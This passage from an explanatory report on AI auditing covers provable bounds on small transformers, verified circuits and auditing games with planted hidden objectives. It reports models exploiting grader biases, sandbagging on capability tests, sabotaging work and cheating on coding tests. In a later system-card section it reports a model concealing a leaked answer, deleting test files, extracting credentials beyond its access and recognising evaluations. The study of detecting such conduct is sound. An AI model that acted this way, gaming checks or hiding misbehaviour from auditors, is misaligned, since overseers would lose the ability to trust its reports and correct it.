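Using worst cases can also make a bound weaker than necessary. For example, two parts of the model may both depend on the last number. A quick calculation finds the worst case for each part separately, so one worst case may require the last number to be 5 and the other may require it to be 60, which can't both be true. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part into the other before finding the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

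### Unexplained dimensions

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values that the explanation doesn't determine and that C has to take directly from the model. Brute force uses no explanation, so it needs 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, which makes 2³⁰ (about a billion) unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof breaks the model into a few tables of at most 64 × 64 numbers and leaves only about 16,000 unexplained dimensions.

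Shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the idea that shortening a proof requires understanding the model. The researchers could not find a way to bound the copying step with little compute, and they think this is partly because they don't fully understand how the weights implement copying.

However, the proofs that used more understanding generally gave worse bounds, because they simplify the model more and each simplification loses some accuracy. It is fairer to compare different models using the same type of proof. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that the attention scores follow a single pattern, in which only a number's size matters. With these proofs, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models that followed the pattern more closely. The bound can therefore measure how well an explanation fits a model.

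### How small errors compound

The table of attention scores is the product of four tables of weights. The size pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so a one-pattern approximation of the whole table is very accurate. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each of the four tables this way before multiplying them. The errors were small, but the accuracy bound had to cover the worst way they could combine. The bound was useless because the error in that worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

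Suppose a calculation adds 64 errors of equal size. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 8 times a single error, because most of them cancel. In the worst case, it is 64 times a single error. After three such steps in a row, the worst case is 8³, or 512, times the typical case. A proof can rule out the worst case only if it shows why the errors cancel.

Depth makes this harder, because each layer can amplify the errors of earlier layers. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula that bounds the total error of a model built from a sequence of blocks. Let εᵢ be the error that block i introduces, and let Lⱼ be the largest factor by which block j can multiply a difference in its input. The total error is at most the sum, over all blocks i, of εᵢ times the product of Lⱼ for every later block j. With 20 blocks that each introduce an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.2 if no block amplifies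 errors and more than 10,000 if each block can double them.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, human-understandable reason why errors stay small in a real network. They suggest that heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, like those the Alignment Research Center is developing, might replace worst-case bounds. This would avoid the compounding problem but give up the certainty of a proof.

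### Modular addition and permutations

The model that finds the largest number has no MLP layers, which contain a large share of the weights in most transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP in a model that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. They argue that an unexplained MLP leaves so many free parameters that it weakens both worst-case guarantees and anomaly detection.

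The model represents each number as a point on a circle and averages the two points. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, at half the sum of their angles, so the MLP has to double this angle. Yip and colleagues found that it does so by approximating an integral. For numbers a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

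with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, apart from multiples of 59. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve.

The neurons' sum differs from the true integral by 3–5%. Without checking every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the difference in the main model is at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% provides some information, but these are more than ten times the real error. Neighbouring rectangles partly cancel each other's errors, and the researchers found no efficient way to include this in the proof. The bound also covers only the MLP's approximation of the integral, not the accuracy of the whole model.

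Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. Two earlier groups of researchers had given different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, based on a symmetry in the weights, and wrote a verifier that takes a network and an explanation and does the following:

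1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It calculates how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts an input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

The second step needs only one run of the idealised network because of the symmetry. The whole procedure took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing all 14,400 inputs. This saving is small but would grow with the number of possible rearrangements.

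Wu and colleagues require the verifier's bound on the network's accuracy to be valid whatever explanation it receives. A dishonest developer could therefore supply the explanation without being able to raise the bound above the true accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's "train and explain" scheme lacks this protection.

The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and almost nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation, such as some that lacked part of the symmetry. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that showed neither of the known departures from the explanation.

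A verifier based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. A more common test, which alters parts of a network and observes how its output changes, seemed to support that explanation even for a network where it could not be correct. Still, Wu and colleagues regard a useless bound as only weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be partly right or the researchers may have made the verifier more conservative than necessary.

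### Attempts on larger models

Researchers have to design each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that represents a model's activations in many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. At each layer of the model, the proof adds the amplified error from the previous layer to a new error, partly caused by features interacting inside neurons.

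The paper tested this on small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model. To reduce the interactions, the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty that concentrates each neuron's input in one feature. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the crosscoder could reproduce, up from 10% without the penalty. But the crosscoders' reconstructions became much less faithful in later layers, even with all features included.

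*BlockCert* proves its error formula in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and applies it to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The paper assumes a limit on how much blocks amplify errors, because it could not prove one for every block, and it measures the blocks' own errors on recorded prompts. Lean therefore confirms only that the error bound follows from these figures, which may not hold for other prompts.

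A claim about a single internal mechanism is easier to prove. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tested both on 60 sentences, with changes of up to 0.0005 in the numbers that represent the words. The researchers could prove that the position receiving the most attention would stay the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. These first-layer results don't rely on the sampled error estimates behind the paper's whole-model certificates, but they cover only tiny changes to the input and show where a head attends, not what the model does with that information.

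As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published compact proof that gives a useful accuracy bound for a whole language model, and none written by an AI system. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes scaling the method to much larger models as an open problem. An AI system could do much of the work now done by hand, but it would still need to find a reason errors don't compound, if one exists.

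### Circuits that provably agree with the model

A less ambitious use of proof is to show that a circuit, a part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour, really gives the same outputs as the whole network. Researchers normally test this by fixing the activations of all other components, for example at zero, and comparing outputs on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. Let f_G be the network's output and f_C the circuit's output when everything else is fixed. Their first guarantee is that

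‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z,

where δ is a chosen tolerance and Z might contain every image within a small distance of some given images.

Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

Their second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. Setting these to zero is arbitrary, because they may never take that value in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore keep the image fixed and let these components take any values that an input in Z could give them. For all such values, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's original output.

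The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, leaving each one out only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee without it. Hadad and colleagues compared this search with a version that used sample inputs instead of the verifier, on four kinds of image classifier. The table shows the average circuit sizes, counted in neurons for the digit classifiers and in convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the others.

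| Images | Size, found by sampling | Size, found by proof | Sampled circuits that agreed throughout the region | Time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

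The proven circuits agreed in every case, but this was guaranteed because the search keeps only what the verifier can prove. The sampled circuits often failed, even though the regions were small and these circuits were only slightly smaller than the proven ones. The results for the second guarantee were similar. When the researchers found circuits by setting the other components to zero or to their average values, only 33–63% of the circuits satisfied it. Sampling took less than a second on average, while the proof-based search took up to 90 minutes.

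### Minimal circuits

A circuit that contains unnecessary components is a poor explanation, so Hadad and colleagues also study what it means for a circuit to be minimal. They use a toy network that takes two input bits and outputs the second. It has six components, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The first component outputs the second input bit. The second and third both output the first input bit, so they cancel each other out.

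A circuit made of the first three components can give the right output, fail if any one of them is removed, and still work if the second and third are removed together. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish circuits that break if any single component is removed, circuits that break if any group of components is removed, and the smallest working circuit. They prove that their one-at-a-time search finds a circuit of the second kind if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Requiring both of their guarantees ensures that this condition holds, under some further assumptions.

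One way to search for the smallest circuit is to look for groups of components whose removal would break every circuit. Any working circuit must include at least one component from each group, so the smallest set that does this gives a lower limit on circuit size. If the verifier can prove that this set works as a circuit, it is the smallest possible.

Even these guarantees don't identify a single correct explanation. In the toy network, the second component outputs the first input bit, and the fourth outputs 1 if the two input bits differ. Together, they recover the second bit. This pair and the first component alone each match the network's output on every input, and neither contains anything unnecessary. The network contains both, but they compute the answer in different ways.

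A more serious problem for auditors looking for hidden goals is that the search might discard a dormant objective. If a component affects the output only when the model receives a trigger outside the region Z, the search would remove it because it makes no difference inside Z. The remaining circuit would still satisfy every guarantee.

### What a theorem about a goal could state

A proof of accuracy shows that a model's answers are right, and a proof about a circuit shows that part of a network matches the whole. Neither proof limits which outcomes the computation tends to bring about in other situations. Gross and colleagues' template would work with any mathematically defined score f, so the harder problem is to define a score that captures an objective.

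One could write the intended objective as a function U and set f to 1 whenever the model chooses the action that U ranks highest. The resulting theorem would still be about accuracy, with U's top-ranked action as the right answer. A model with a different objective could choose the same actions in every situation the theorem covers.

A theorem could instead describe how the model chooses. In the small transformer, attention scores rise with the size of the number, which shows that the head selects for larger numbers. Suppose a delivery company's model scores possible routes in one component and always picks the highest-scoring route. A theorem might state that for any two routes in a defined set, the faster safe route gets the higher score. This is closer to a statement about a goal, because it covers routes the model was never tested on. Such a theorem would require people to locate the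 scoring component, describe the routes formally and prove that nothing else affects the choice. A large language model may have no such component.

Another possibility is to prove that some internal information doesn't affect the output. Suppose researchers find the activations that represent whether the model is being tested. They could try to prove that the model's action stays the same whatever values those activations take, much as Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output hardly changes when other components vary. This would rule out one way the model could behave well only in tests, without requiring a definition of the intended goal. However, the model might also represent the same information in activations that the researchers missed, which the proof would not cover.

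All three options also require a mathematical description of the situations in which the theorem holds. For the transformer, these are all lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A theorem about the objective of a model that acts in the world would need a description of the situations the model might face and of what its actions would cause, which is much harder to write.

### Whether the need for understanding is informative

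Proving a bound by brute force requires no understanding of the model but is impossible for a large one. A developer that could prove a strong bound with a short calculation would therefore have found real structure in the model. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, because a good explanation has to give a tight bound and be simple enough to check efficiently.

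This understanding may be irrelevant to the model's goals, though. To prove that a chess program always makes legal moves, one might need to know exactly how it represents the board but nothing about why it chooses one legal move over another. A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because the cause could be a hidden mechanism in the model, compounding errors, or an overly conservative verifier. Since nobody can yet prove a useful bound for any large language model, a failure is no reason to suspect one model more than another.

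People may also be unable to understand some of what a model has learned. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which a model can use but nobody can translate into human terms. If such concepts are important to a model's behaviour, people could not write the explanation that a proof needs. A program might still find an explanation, and a verifier like that of Wu and colleagues could use it safely. This would give people a valid proof of the stated property but tell them little else about the model. The proof could therefore help an audit of the model's goals only if the property concerned those goals.

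## Audits that search for a planted objective

Many auditors look for a model's goals directly rather than through proofs. They question the model, search its training data, and read its activations, then state what they think its goals are. Nobody knows the actual goals of an ordinary model, so researchers test these methods on model organisms, models they have deliberately given a known flaw. In an auditing game, one group plants the flaw and another group, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it.

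### A model that exploits its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game they had run. The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The team had trained it on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and to numbers with needless decimal places. The model wrote answers that fitted these biases but hid why it did so.

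In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar model had a general objective or only a list of odd habits. They built the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and left five biases out of the examples that taught it to exploit the others. The model exploited those five as well, so it was pursuing high scores even in situations it had not practiced.

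*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the original model and three found its planted objective. The same people can't repeat the audit because they now know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator, a language model that can chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the investigator used the interpretability tools to find signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it.

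The investigator found the full objective in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had also used this auditing game to develop the investigator, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

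### Tools for reading activations

Auditors mainly use five kinds of tool to read or alter activations:

- A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. An auditor might record activations while a model makes honest and dishonest statements, fit a formula that separates the two, and apply it to new answers.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. People or language models label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.
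- The logit lens takes activations from an intermediate layer and applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for the next word. The result shows which words the model favours at that point. A newer version, the Jacobian lens, corrects for differences between layers.
- Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it writes. The pattern might be the average difference between activations for honest and dishonest answers. The auditor then compares the steered answers with normal ones.
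- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.

Sparse autoencoders were among the tools in the original game. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used one to list the 20 features that were most active as the model began its answers. One of these features was also active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or quoting a country's population. This suggests that one mechanism was behind many behaviours that look unrelated in the model's answers.

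An auditor might still have missed the connection. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds to a mixture of technical subjects, including chemistry and machine learning, so its label would not have mentioned reward models. The researchers did not run a game with this model and are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor. Marks and colleagues had trained the autoencoder in the original game on the invented documents, which gave it an advantage.

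### The sandbagging game

A model sandbags when it hides its true ability on a test. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests. The other three were harmless, but two of these had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as overusing double negatives.

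A blue team had 160 hours of work to identify which of five models were sandbagging. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used deception probes. It classified only one model correctly, whereas coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was a sandbagger, should be released. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, because it could win only by assigning at least 90% confidence to every sandbagger.

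Black-box methods caused most of these errors. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Changing the prompt often improved the harmless models' scores as much as Cedar's. One of the harmless models was a copy of a small model that the blue team already knew to be harmless, with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected it to be more capable and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

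Probes gave better evidence. On many tests, Cedar's deception scores were clearly higher than those of the known harmless model. But double negatives and repeated answer options also raised the scores of one harmless model and of Oak, the other sandbagger. The blue team disregarded the probes for Oak because they failed the team's own checks. It had no reliable way to tell which of the remaining signals were real, and it hardly used them in its final judgments.

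In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could also train the models. Training them on a single correct answer to a test question brought out Cedar's hidden ability, and the blue team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. However, the same training improved one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by ten percentage points, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The blue team ended with two of five correct. It ran out of time to train Oak on the one test where Oak sandbagged. A later experiment showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

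After the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, the researchers tried other white-box methods. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found features related to hedging and programming errors in the sandbaggers. But the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model on these tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though the model wasn't refusing anything, and an auditor could have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights can also disrupt sandbagging. With noise, a model's best score was on average 9.4% higher than its normal score where it sandbagged and 3.8% higher where it didn't, but the results varied too much for the researchers to identify sandbaggers reliably.

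Removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who trains a model on correct answers can measure its ability without knowing whether it had been sandbagging. This training helps with tests of ability but doesn't reveal why the model was underperforming. It also requires a supply of correct answers, and a model that sandbags for reasons of its own may resist it more than these models did.

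### AuditBench

The game's ten models, including five from a practice round, were too few for Taylor and colleagues to estimate detection rates. *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the rest from documents that described it. Within each half, some models resist questioning more strongly than others.

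The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. In each run it wrote about 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
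|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue a plain text, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
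| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and resisted questioning less strongly. On these, the five white-box tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and resisted less strongly. On models that resisted more strongly, they did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and resisted strongly, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

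A tool that performs poorly on average can still be valuable for detecting a particular behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs.

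The scoring is lenient because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. False alarms were the blue team's most common error in the sandbagging game, which included harmless models.

### Evidence that auditors miss

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigator's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

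Investigators often failed to use a tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. When they could choose the first words of an answer, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model made up for much of this by automatically trying many varied prompts.

Some tools distracted investigators from better strategies. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and investigators wasted time following up these reports. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.

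Investigators also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. The researchers expect that this gap between evidence and conclusion may narrow as agents improve.

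Evidence can also get lost when an auditor summarises it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. Three of the five models sabotaged work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A human auditor, given two hours to examine the results, classified all five models correctly.

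The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost in the overall summary because thousands of other transcripts contained milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes or if it noticed it was being tested.

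### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Success on model organisms matters for real audits only if the tools work similarly on goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might affect the activations more diffusely and be harder to find. Three other studies from 2026 tested how much the results depend on the way researchers make their model organisms.

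Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, note that if a model readily explains its own behaviour, a white-box tool may appear to succeed when simple questions would have worked just as well. To control for this, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some had no training in explaining it, and others confidently described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

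| Additional information for the auditor | Model explains truthfully | No training in explaining | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. It was the most accurate method unless the model explained its rule truthfully. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any column.

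Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in its relevance-patching score, but only about 2% of the variation for the logit lens, where 47% depended on which fact it was. The logit lens mostly revealed the content of the model's input, and much less about what determined its decision. An auditor who finds a representation of "oversight" in a model's activations has a similar problem, because the model could represent oversight without that representation affecting what it does.

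Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the examples the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. Then W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. If I is 0.005 nats, the improvement is at most five percentage points. If the examples and explanation already reveal the rule, I is zero and no white-box tool can help.

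In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to detect differed between quirks. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one family they tested, so chance probably doesn't explain the variation.

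Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another quirky model's answers, compared with 41.1% in models that the researchers had trained directly. One of the seven methods of instilling quirks built the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. Activation oracles and steering nearly always had their lowest or second-lowest results on models trained this way.

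The best results in this study also came from comparing a model's activations with its activations before it had the quirk. An auditor looking for a goal that arose naturally might not have a clean version of the model. Szablewski and colleagues found that tools often performed poorly without one.

The studies so far suggest that realistic flaws are harder to find, but *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found evidence that sometimes suggests the opposite. It argues that a model organism should keep the abilities and natural style of the model it came from. Many of the *Pando* models did not, scoring 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of conversation and 46.7% as high on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked.

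Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a method that did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so damage from training may explain part of its failure in *Pando*. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens also worked better on more knowledgeable models, and the correlation between its performance and their knowledge was 0.76.

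Their own model organisms, which have planted biases in medical reasoning, gave mixed results. Among models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those that kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations and don't show that realism caused the differences. The three studies don't settle whether a natural goal would be easier or harder to find than a planted one, and the answer may depend on both the goal and the tool.

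### What a detection rate certifies

A detection rate is the share of known cases that an audit method finds. It is an average-case claim about a particular set of planted flaws, models and auditor. Outsiders can check the figures for *AuditBench* without trusting its developers, because the models, the investigator and the evaluation code are public. Reproducing those figures wouldn't show whether the same rate applies to a new model's real goals.

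A small test is consistent with a wide range of detection rates. In the test at Anthropic, the auditor caught all three saboteurs, which would happen about 5% of the time even if the true detection rate were only 37%. Three successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is above about 37%, and this applies only to saboteurs drawn from the same population as these three.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability q that a model has a hidden goal, and her method finds such goals at a rate d without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden goal is

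q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

If the prior probability of a hidden goal (q) is 10% and the audit's detection rate (d) is 58%, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal to about 4.5%. But, as with behavioural tests, a clean result can't rule out a kind of goal that the method can't detect, so it limits that probability only to the extent that real goals resemble planted ones.

Repeating an audit may help less than expected because misses tend to cluster on particular goals. If a method with a 58% detection rate missed goals at random, five audits would all miss the same goal only about 1.3% of the time. But with chat alone, the *AuditBench* investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users' mistakes in only 17. Further runs would mostly find the same easily detected behaviours.

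These rates also don't cover the deliberate concealment studied in the backdoor game. The rules of the sandbagging game, for example, barred the red team from training models against white-box detectors.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their model types best represents future systems, and they recommend testing tools on many types. A cautious auditor could therefore use the detection rate for the hardest type instead of the overall average. In *AuditBench*, that rate was 22.2% averaged across tools. With the same starting probability of 10% and no false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden goal only to about 8%.

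## Internal evidence in audits of released models and who can check it

Developers now use some of these tools on models they are about to release, which have no planted flaw to score the results against. Companies publish the findings in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, an early example from 2025, describes experiments in which researchers suppressed internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The company's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports more experiments of this kind, along with readings of the model's activations while it was breaking rules.

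### Reading activations during misbehaviour

Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos Preview internally represented its worst actions as violations as it carried them out. In one transcript from internal use, the instructions barred the model from reading certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote too broad a search query, which returned the answer. It submitted this answer without mentioning the leak. It also widened the stated margin of error, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

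A sparse autoencoder showed no worrying features while the model wrote the query. Features related to cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features related to avoiding suspicion were active when the model widened the range. Descriptions from an activation verbalizer, Anthropic's name for a kind of activation oracle, fitted this account. The researchers concluded that the query was probably an accident and the concealment was not.

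The evidence for concealment is strong, partly because there were already signs of it in the model's written reasoning. The evidence for an accident is weaker because it depends on the autoencoder finding no worrying feature. In another episode, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to change test files. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, but the autoencoder showed no feature related to graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. The same limitation could explain why no worrying feature appeared during the database query.

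An active feature can be ambiguous too. When Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing this feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often refused to go on. An auditor who only sees that the feature is active therefore can't tell whether it makes the action more or less likely. Steering can help determine this, but the result may differ in another context.

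Anthropic also searched for such episodes systematically. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature for a concept such as deception was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A program based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then read the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave without activating them.

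### Suspicion of being tested

A model's good behaviour is weaker evidence that its objective is the intended one if the model suspects a test, because a model with a bad objective might behave well for that reason. Suppose a model with the intended objective passes each test scenario 99% of the time. A model with a bad objective passes half the time if it suspects nothing, but 99% of the time if it suspects a test. If neither model ever suspects a test, ten passes in a row favour the intended objective by about 900 to 1. If both suspect a test in 96% of scenarios, the ratio is only about 1.2 to 1.

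The figure of 96% comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true, and a model that does either may still behave as it normally would. An auditor therefore gets the ratio of 1.2 to 1 by assuming that suspicion always makes a bad model behave well.

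A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. To measure unspoken suspicion in Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied the verbalizer to the activations just before each of the model's replies. In one remaining scenario, a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium through a shopping assistant. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, without suggesting that the request was artificial. The verbalizer's output described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

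Across the audit, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding work at the company showed signs of such awareness. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic cautions that false positives could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

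For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a different measure. An automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and another model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These four percentages are comparable with each other, but not with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns, or with the Institute's 96%.

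OpenAI, like Anthropic, finds that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). More realistic data and tool responses can make a test harder to recognise, but developers would have to keep improving them as models become more capable.

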